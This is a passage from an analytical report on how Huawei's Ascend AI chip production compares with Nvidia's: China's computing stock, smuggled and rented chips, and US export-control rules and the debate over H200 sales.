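| Total gap in computing power | About 200× | About 100× |

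In 2026 nearly all of the gap comes from memory supply. By 2028 memory supply contributes only slightly more than per-chip performance. Per-chip performance would become the larger factor after that if Chinese HBM production keeps growing and Nvidia's chips keep improving faster than Huawei's.

The timing depends on a design choice that Nvidia may not have made yet. Epoch AI assumes that most of Nvidia's 2028 chips will be Rubin Ultras with 256 gigabytes of memory each, but reports have ranged from 192 gigabytes to 1 terabyte. If every Nvidia chip that year were a Rubin Ultra with 1 terabyte and the same throughput, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would be only about 2.3 times, and memory supply would still be Huawei's main problem. Huawei could also use less memory per unit of computing power, but it would then need more logic dies, and SMIC's output could become the limit.

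The shift is also less clear for work that depends on memory bandwidth. In 2026, Ascend chips have slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to lead by a factor of 2.9 in 2028, much less than its 11-fold lead in usable HBM.

More memory would narrow the gap but not close it. In one scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Epoch AI calls this implausible, and Huawei would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. In another, Chinese memory makers start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30 percent of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The 2030 estimate is very rough because it assumes Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, whose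 specifications Epoch AI had to guess.

### Production, installed stock and access

A low share of annual production does not mean that Chinese companies have an equally low share of the world's computing power. They own chips bought in earlier years, some of them from Nvidia, and they rent others abroad. These quantities need separate estimates:

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Comparison |
|---|---:|---|
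| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 | 3.8% of Nvidia's production |
| Chips owned by Chinese companies at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled ones | About 1 million | Just over 5% of the world's stock |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 | About 3% of the world's stock |
| Computing power available to China, including smuggled and rented chips | 2.8 million | About an eighth of the world's stock or slightly more |

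The second row comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips in China. It puts Google's stock at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, and the combined share of five US companies at more than 70 percent. During 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of computing power in China, at least on paper.

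ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 analysis, provides the broadest estimate. It adds four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

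This estimate of China's access to computing power is sound to use if its range is reported with it. It does not subtract chips that have worn out. A reader's comment on the article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million PFLOPS at the end of 2025. If that figure is for FP16, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. But FP16 is a guess, and if the figure is for 8-bit computation, it equals only 800,000 H100s.

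One new case can change smuggling estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggled computing power in two ways. It first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. This gives a median of 530,000. It then multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles, which gives 700,000. Combining the two estimates gives 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch AI thinks could be from 10 to 80 percent. Using Epoch AI's median in ChinaTalk's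 total would raise that total to about 3 million.

Rented chips are the largest source of computing power and the hardest to count. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips are equivalent to about 34,000 H100s, only 3 percent of ChinaTalk's estimate for rented computing power. Since November 2026, BIS has required a license for rentals above 12,000,000 TPP. A deal the size of Tencent's would be about 45 times that threshold, so the rented total may shrink.

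The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This is unconvincing, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other, not with China.

Legal imports could also change the total quickly. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sends China three million H200s in 2026, which would provide more than three times the computing power Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that only 250,000 H200s have been made for China so far, and some of those may not have arrived.

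Without large imports or new rentals, China's share of the world's computing power would fall even as its total grew. Adding Huawei's 2026 production to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million gives China about 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's production alone would more than double the world's stock of roughly 20 million, so China's share would drop from about 14 percent to 8 percent or less.

### Checking the total against demand

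ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* also arrives at 2.8 million, by estimating how much work China's chips do:

1. Running finished models requires 237,000 H100-equivalents working continuously.
2. Chips assigned to this work are busy about 55 percent of the time, so it requires 431,000 of them.
3. Training requires another 128,000, for a minimum of about 558,000.
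4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, so the total is 558,000 ÷ 0.2, or 2.8 million.

The match with the supply estimate is weaker evidence than it looks. The author considers anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible in the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The method also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips waiting for work. Computing in progress at an average moment is about 271,000 H100-equivalents, including 34,000 for training. Dividing the 271,000 by 20 percent gives only about 1.4 million.

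### Whether Nvidia's output is the right yardstick

Nvidia sells chips worldwide, so Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's compares the two companies as producers but doesn't show whether China has enough computing power for its own companies.

On paper, Huawei's 2026 production would comfortably cover all the work in ChinaTalk's minimum estimate of 558,000 H100-equivalents. But if demand for running models grows fivefold in a year, as ChinaTalk says it has worldwide, the minimum would rise to about 2.3 million. If demand only doubles, the minimum would be about 990,000, a little more than Huawei's production for the year. Chinese companies also have their existing chips, however.

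The long waits for Ascend chips suggest a shortage. McGuire adds that the computing power used to train a leading model has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2018. Even in his high case, Huawei's output grows much more slowly, roughly doubling in 2026 and rising by 60 percent in 2027. These figures support his view that China's shortage of computing power will worsen, even without a comparison to Nvidia.

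### What concentrating the chips would change

A national total is also a poor guide to the largest model one laboratory can train. According to Epoch AI, the US company xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei's entire 2026 output exceeds that on paper, so a Chinese laboratory that received most of it would have about as much computing power as a leading American one had a year earlier.

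In practice, Huawei has spread its chips among many customers. Digital Trends' *Huawei just laid out its 2027 AI chip plans* reports that Huawei has delivered 1,000 or more linked systems to over 370 customers. If each system has 384 chips, the average customer received about 1,000 chips, far too few to train a leading model. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, also cited the spread of chips among dozens of developers as one reason Ascend chips were unlikely to produce leading models.

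Mint's *China's Nvidia alternative?*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek wants to concentrate at least 160,000 950DTs in one data center in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, and Huawei may need more than a year to deliver them. By Epoch AI's rating, they equal about 81,000 H100s, or 65,000 if they are the 28-core version. For comparison, McGuire put the largest data center operating in late 2025, xAI's Colossus, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s, which have the same peak throughput as H100s.

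A large cluster of weak chips may be less useful than its total computing power suggests. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two hypothetical countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. The first has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the most advanced, and the second has about 7 million, including only 50,000 of the most advanced. The article argues that only the first could train the next generation of models, because the second would lose too much time moving data within and between its chips.

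The argument is sound for the example, but most chips in the second country are older hardware or chips like the H20, which has about a fifth of the 910C's TPP. A cluster of 950DTs would reach the same total computing power with fewer, faster chips, connected by a network Huawei designed for this purpose. Such a network's performance with 100,000 or more chips is still unproven.

DeepSeek plans to run models on its 950DTs and keep training them on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman describe similar plans at ByteDance and Tencent. Each Ascend chip used to run models for users can free an Nvidia chip for training, so Ascend chips can help Chinese laboratories train larger models even if the laboratories train only on Nvidia chips.

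## What the ratings decide in export control law and policy

Ascend chips' ratings have legal effects even though no US company exports the chips. If a Chinese chip meets the 3A090 thresholds and its makers used American technology, they probably needed a US license, and anyone who later buys or uses the chip may face penalties. Officials and lawmakers also use the ratings to argue over which American chips China should be allowed to buy.

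### How US rules reach a chip designed in China

US rules can cover a foreign-made chip if its designer used certain American software or technology, or if the foundry used equipment derived from them. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), this is likely for every chip at the 3A090 level designed by a company headquartered in China, wherever the foundry is.

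The companies involved then probably needed one license to send the design files to the foundry and another to deliver the finished chips. BIS reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. The case-by-case review it introduced in January 2026 covers only exports from the United States, so it would not help a Chinese designer whose chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

A chip made for Huawei can require a license whatever its rating. BIS adds footnotes to some companies' entries on its Entity List of restricted foreign organizations, and these footnotes extend US controls to foreign-made goods in any transaction involving those companies. Huawei has such a footnote, so a foundry that uses American technology needs a license to make even a slow chip for it. The rating matters more for Chinese designers without a footnote, including any that secretly order chips for Huawei.

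### The warning about using Ascend chips

General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations forbids anyone to buy, sell, transport, service or use a controlled item they know is connected with a violation. BIS applied this to Chinese AI chips in its guidance of May 13, 2025, writing that they were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls" and that using them "risks violating U.S. export controls".

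BIS named three chips that it presumes are covered by the prohibition: the 910B, the 910C and the 910D, a successor that Huawei was still developing. It called the list illustrative and promised updates, but appears not to have added the 950. The guidance still covers the 950, because it applies to any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 parameters, and every version of the 950 has a TPP above 4,800.

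The guidance covers any chip that meets either paragraph of 3A090, so it would still cover the 910B4 if an I/O die moved the chip from paragraph a to paragraph b. A high rating does not prove a violation. The fastest model of the first Ascend 910 is above the present threshold, but TSMC began making that generation in 2019, before the threshold existed.

The Commerce Department's first announcement was blunter than the guidance. According to the Japan Times, it described the use of Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" as a breach of US export controls, and China accused the Trump administration of undermining recent trade talks in Geneva. The later revision, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), mentions only "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs, including specific Huawei Ascend chips".

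The softer wording is closer to the law, since a user breaks General Prohibition 10 only if it knows of a violation. BIS tells prospective users to ask their supplier whether the necessary licenses exist, both for sending the production technology to the foundry and for delivering the chip. A company that ignores this advice would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know of a violation.

BIS also says it will not take action against anyone who obtains one of these chips solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing. This protects the teardowns that provide much of the evidence for ratings.

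### Why TSMC could not rely on its customer

A license requirement based on performance works only if the foundry knows how fast the chip is. Huawei obtained at least 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the 2020 rule meant to prevent this. In a letter to BIS (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, says that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. He dates the exports to 2023 and 2024.

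TechInsights found TSMC's dies in Ascend processors in October 2024. According to a letter from Moolenaar, a lawmaker, TSMC faces a potential penalty of $1 billion and has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. The letter is based partly on SemiAnalysis and is not an official finding.

TSMC would have needed a license if it had known either that the dies were for Huawei or how fast they were. Moolenaar does not report what performance Sophgo stated. Under the rules in force since late 2023, a data-center chip with a die of 666 square millimeters, the size of the 910B's, is outside 3A090 only if its TPP is below about 2,130. To avoid the license requirement, Sophgo would have had to claim a TPP below that limit, which is less than half the 910B4's rating and a third of the 910B1's.

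A foundry knows the area of every die it makes but usually has to rely on the customer for the chip's TPP. Some Chinese companies were submitting slower designs to stay under the thresholds, so an unusually low figure did not prove that the customer was lying.

BIS's older warning sign, more than 50 billion transistors plus HBM, could also have failed to flag the 910B. Nvidia's A100 has about 54 billion transistors on an 826-square-millimeter die. At the same density, the 910B's die would hold about 44 billion. And a foundry that delivered bare dies would not see HBM.

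### The foundry presumption

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped letting foundries rely on an unvetted customer's word. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* links the change to the diversion of TSMC's chips to Huawei. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a logic chip falls under 3A090.a if it was made on a process of 16/14 nanometers or below, or has non-planar transistors. It must also presume that the chip is for data centers, so a customer can't avoid the control by claiming another purpose.

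The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption:

- **A trusted designer.** BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. It also allowed "authorized" designers from Taiwan and certain other countries, provided they gave the foundry information to pass on to BIS every quarter.
- **Packaging by the foundry.** The foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other restricted countries, and confirms that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
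- **Packaging by an approved company.** One of 24 packaging companies on BIS's initial list confirms the transistor count.

For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Companies headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot become approved or authorized designers. BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A Chinese designer's own statement of TPP, even if true, is therefore not enough to clear a chip, which has to be cleared on its transistor count.

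This largely closed the route the weakened designs had used. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 square millimeters of logic to stay outside 3A090. TSMC's 7-nanometer process is usually listed at about 91 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, 750 square millimeters counts as about 68 billion transistors, more than twice the limit, and the 910B's die would count as about 61 billion.

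The limit can still miss a small, fast chip. At that transistor density, a die with 30 billion transistors would measure about 330 square millimeters. With the 910B1's performance density of 9.6, it would have a TPP of about 3,160 and meet the second test in 3A090.a. It would legally need a license, but a dishonest customer could still hide its performance from the foundry. The customer could not evade the limit by putting two such dies in one package if an approved company did the packaging, because BIS counts the transistors in all the dies.

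BIS meant authorized status to be temporary. From April 13, 2026, designers would have had to apply for full approval and could have stayed authorized for only 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the April date to December 31, 2026.

The presumption came into more serious doubt in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of worldwide chip controls. That rule had introduced the license requirement on which the presumption relied. Moolenaar warned in August 2026 that foundries might conclude they no longer had to check designers outside China, although as far as his committee knew, TSMC and others were still checking them.

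The requirement for Chinese companies was clearer. As Baker McKenzie explains, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule did not cover exports to China or to companies headquartered there. But the requirement would not stop a front company set up elsewhere.

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Morrison Foerster says the same action narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorized. The presumption therefore remains in force, with fewer ways to overcome it than in 2025.

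### The argument over selling the H200

In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS had previously reviewed license applications for such exports under a presumption of denial.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the main official defense the following month. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) quotes him as saying that export controls should evolve with technology and that H200 sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors.

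Both statements could be true even if Huawei has not caught up. They seem to rest mainly on a premise about how access to Nvidia chips affects Chinese developers. Developers who can buy the chips will probably keep using CUDA, while those who cannot have more reason to improve CANN, and Huawei gets the revenue.

The strength of a different argument for the sales, that Huawei already offers something comparable, depends on whether one compares chips, systems or total output:

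- **One chip.** The 910C has 76 percent of the H200's TPP and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. The 950DT has 43 to 55 percent of the TPP and 83 percent of the bandwidth.
- **One system.** A CloudMatrix384 has about as much peak FP16 throughput as 292 H200s, though it needs 384 chips and far more power.
- **Total output.** By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2026 production is about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

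The system comparison is the best evidence for the claim that Huawei can offer a substitute, but it applies only to customers who can get the system. Many cannot, because Huawei's output is limited and its delivery times are long.

McGuire's argument against the sales, made for the Council on Foreign Relations that December, depends on ratings and volume. He expected Huawei's best chip to fall further behind Nvidia's and its total output to remain a small fraction of Nvidia's. If he is right, each H200 sold to China adds computing power that Huawei could not have supplied.

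His volume argument is strong and would hold even if the chip counts were far off. But it does not refute the software argument, because a shortage of Ascend chips is also a reason to think Chinese developers would choose Nvidia if they could. The two sides can accept the same ratings and still disagree about whether to worry more about how much computing power China gets now or about which company's software its developers use later.

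Moolenaar also opposed the decision on grounds of volume. On December 12, Nellis of Reuters reported that Moolenaar had asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain it. Four days later, the House Select Committee on China said in a press release, *Moolenaar* (2025), that China is far behind, particularly in total computing power, and that Huawei's flagship chip appears to have come from Taiwan and South Korea. That account of the chip's origin fits the teardown evidence and weakens any argument that uses the 910C's rating to show what Chinese factories can do.

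### Ascend chips on the January 2026 scale

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the H200 decision into law in January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must be below the ceilings for TPP and memory bandwidth and must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity away from chips for American users. Total exports of a model to China and Macau cannot exceed 50 percent of what the exporter has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS describes this cap in units in one place and in total TPP in another, but the two give the same limit for a single model. Military uses remain prohibited, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

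An independent American laboratory must check the chips before export, but it can test a sample from each batch. This is a rare case in which someone has to verify a TPP figure by testing. The rule covers only exports from the United States, so H200s that TSMC makes in Taiwan have to pass through the US first, which charges a 25 percent tariff when they enter.

Ascend chips are not candidates for these licenses, but placing them on the same scale shows how the ceilings compare with Huawei's products:

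| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Position |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| BIS ceiling | 21,000 | 6,500 | |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 3,200 | Under both |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 8,752 | 4,000 | Under both |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Under both |
| Ascend 960DT, target | 16,000 | 9,600 | Over on bandwidth |
| Ascend 960PR, target | 32,000 | Not needed | Over on TPP |
| Ascend 970, target | 56,000 | Not needed | Over on TPP |

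If Huawei delivers the 960DT as planned in early 2027, it will have about the same TPP as the H200 but twice the bandwidth. That would make the claim that Huawei offers an equivalent much stronger for generating text with a trained model, which depends heavily on memory. These specifications don't show how many 960DTs customers could buy.

### What happened to the sales

On July 14, 2026, Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, James reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). The US was thought to have approved up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the Chinese mainland.

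Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason.

China's import restrictions had become a larger obstacle to H200 sales than US export controls. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, says the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part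 of China, so for BIS those chips had already been exported to China.

The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales, which would come to only $4,000 per chip. Kessler had also described earlier exports as minimal. At a more believable price of $24,000, the same revenue would represent 100,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to China, or the reported number may be too high. The Institute for Progress estimated that only 250,000 H200s had been made for China.

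If the 600,000 chips exist and enter the mainland, they will add about two-thirds as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Beijing's limits on chip imports weaken the argument that allowing the sales will keep Chinese developers on Nvidia's software platform.

### Tying exports to the best chip China makes

Moolenaar had proposed a different approach before the H200 decision. As chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), he wrote to Lutnick on August 25, 2025, asking him to adopt a "rolling technical threshold" that would rise as Chinese chips improved. American companies could sell China chips slightly better than Chinese ones, enough to keep Chinese buyers dependent on US hardware. He opposed selling much better chips because they would help China compete with American AI laboratories and cloud companies.

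According to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*, the permitted chips would be marginally better than the most advanced chips China can produce domestically "at scale". Moolenaar also wanted to cap China's total AI computing power at 10 percent of the United States' total.

The result depends heavily on which Ascend chip serves as the reference. If "marginal" means 10 percent and TPP is the measure, the limits would be:

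| Reference chip | TPP | Export limit | Improvement needed to allow the H200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 950, 28 cores | 6,800 | 7,480 | 133% |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | 8,752 | 9,627 | 81% |
| Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 13,235 | 32% |
| Ascend 960DT, target | 16,000 | 17,600 | None |

Replacing the 910C with the newer 950DT would lower the TPP limit by 27 to 43 percent but raise a limit based on memory bandwidth by 25 percent. A workable rule would therefore have to specify its measure and whether the limit can fall.

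The committee said in 2025 that chips like Nvidia's H20 outperformed what China could mass-produce. By TPP this is wrong, since even the 910B4 is well ahead of the H20. The claim is more plausible for memory bandwidth, where the H20 has 4 TB/s and the 910C has 3.2 TB/s.

"Domestically" and "at scale" leave even more room for disagreement. An estimated 653,000 910Cs shipped in 2025, easily enough to qualify on volume alone, but many contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. If the reference chip must have Chinese-made logic and memory, the 910C is a poor choice, and the 950DT may not qualify either, because Chinese companies were still struggling to make HBM in volume in late 2026.

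That could leave the 950PR, if Epoch AI is right that it uses a simpler kind of memory that China can supply. The chip's memory bandwidth is at most 1.6 TB/s, so a limit 10 percent higher would exclude even the H20.

The 10 percent cap on total computing power would need similar definitions. At the end of 2025, the world stock was equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Five US companies owned more than 70 percent of it, or at least 14 million, and 10 percent of that is 1.4 million. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, excluding smuggled chips, which would leave room for about 400,000 H200s. ChinaTalk's estimate for computing power inside China, which includes smuggled chips, is 1.8 million, already over the cap. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad bring the total to 2.8 million, twice the cap.
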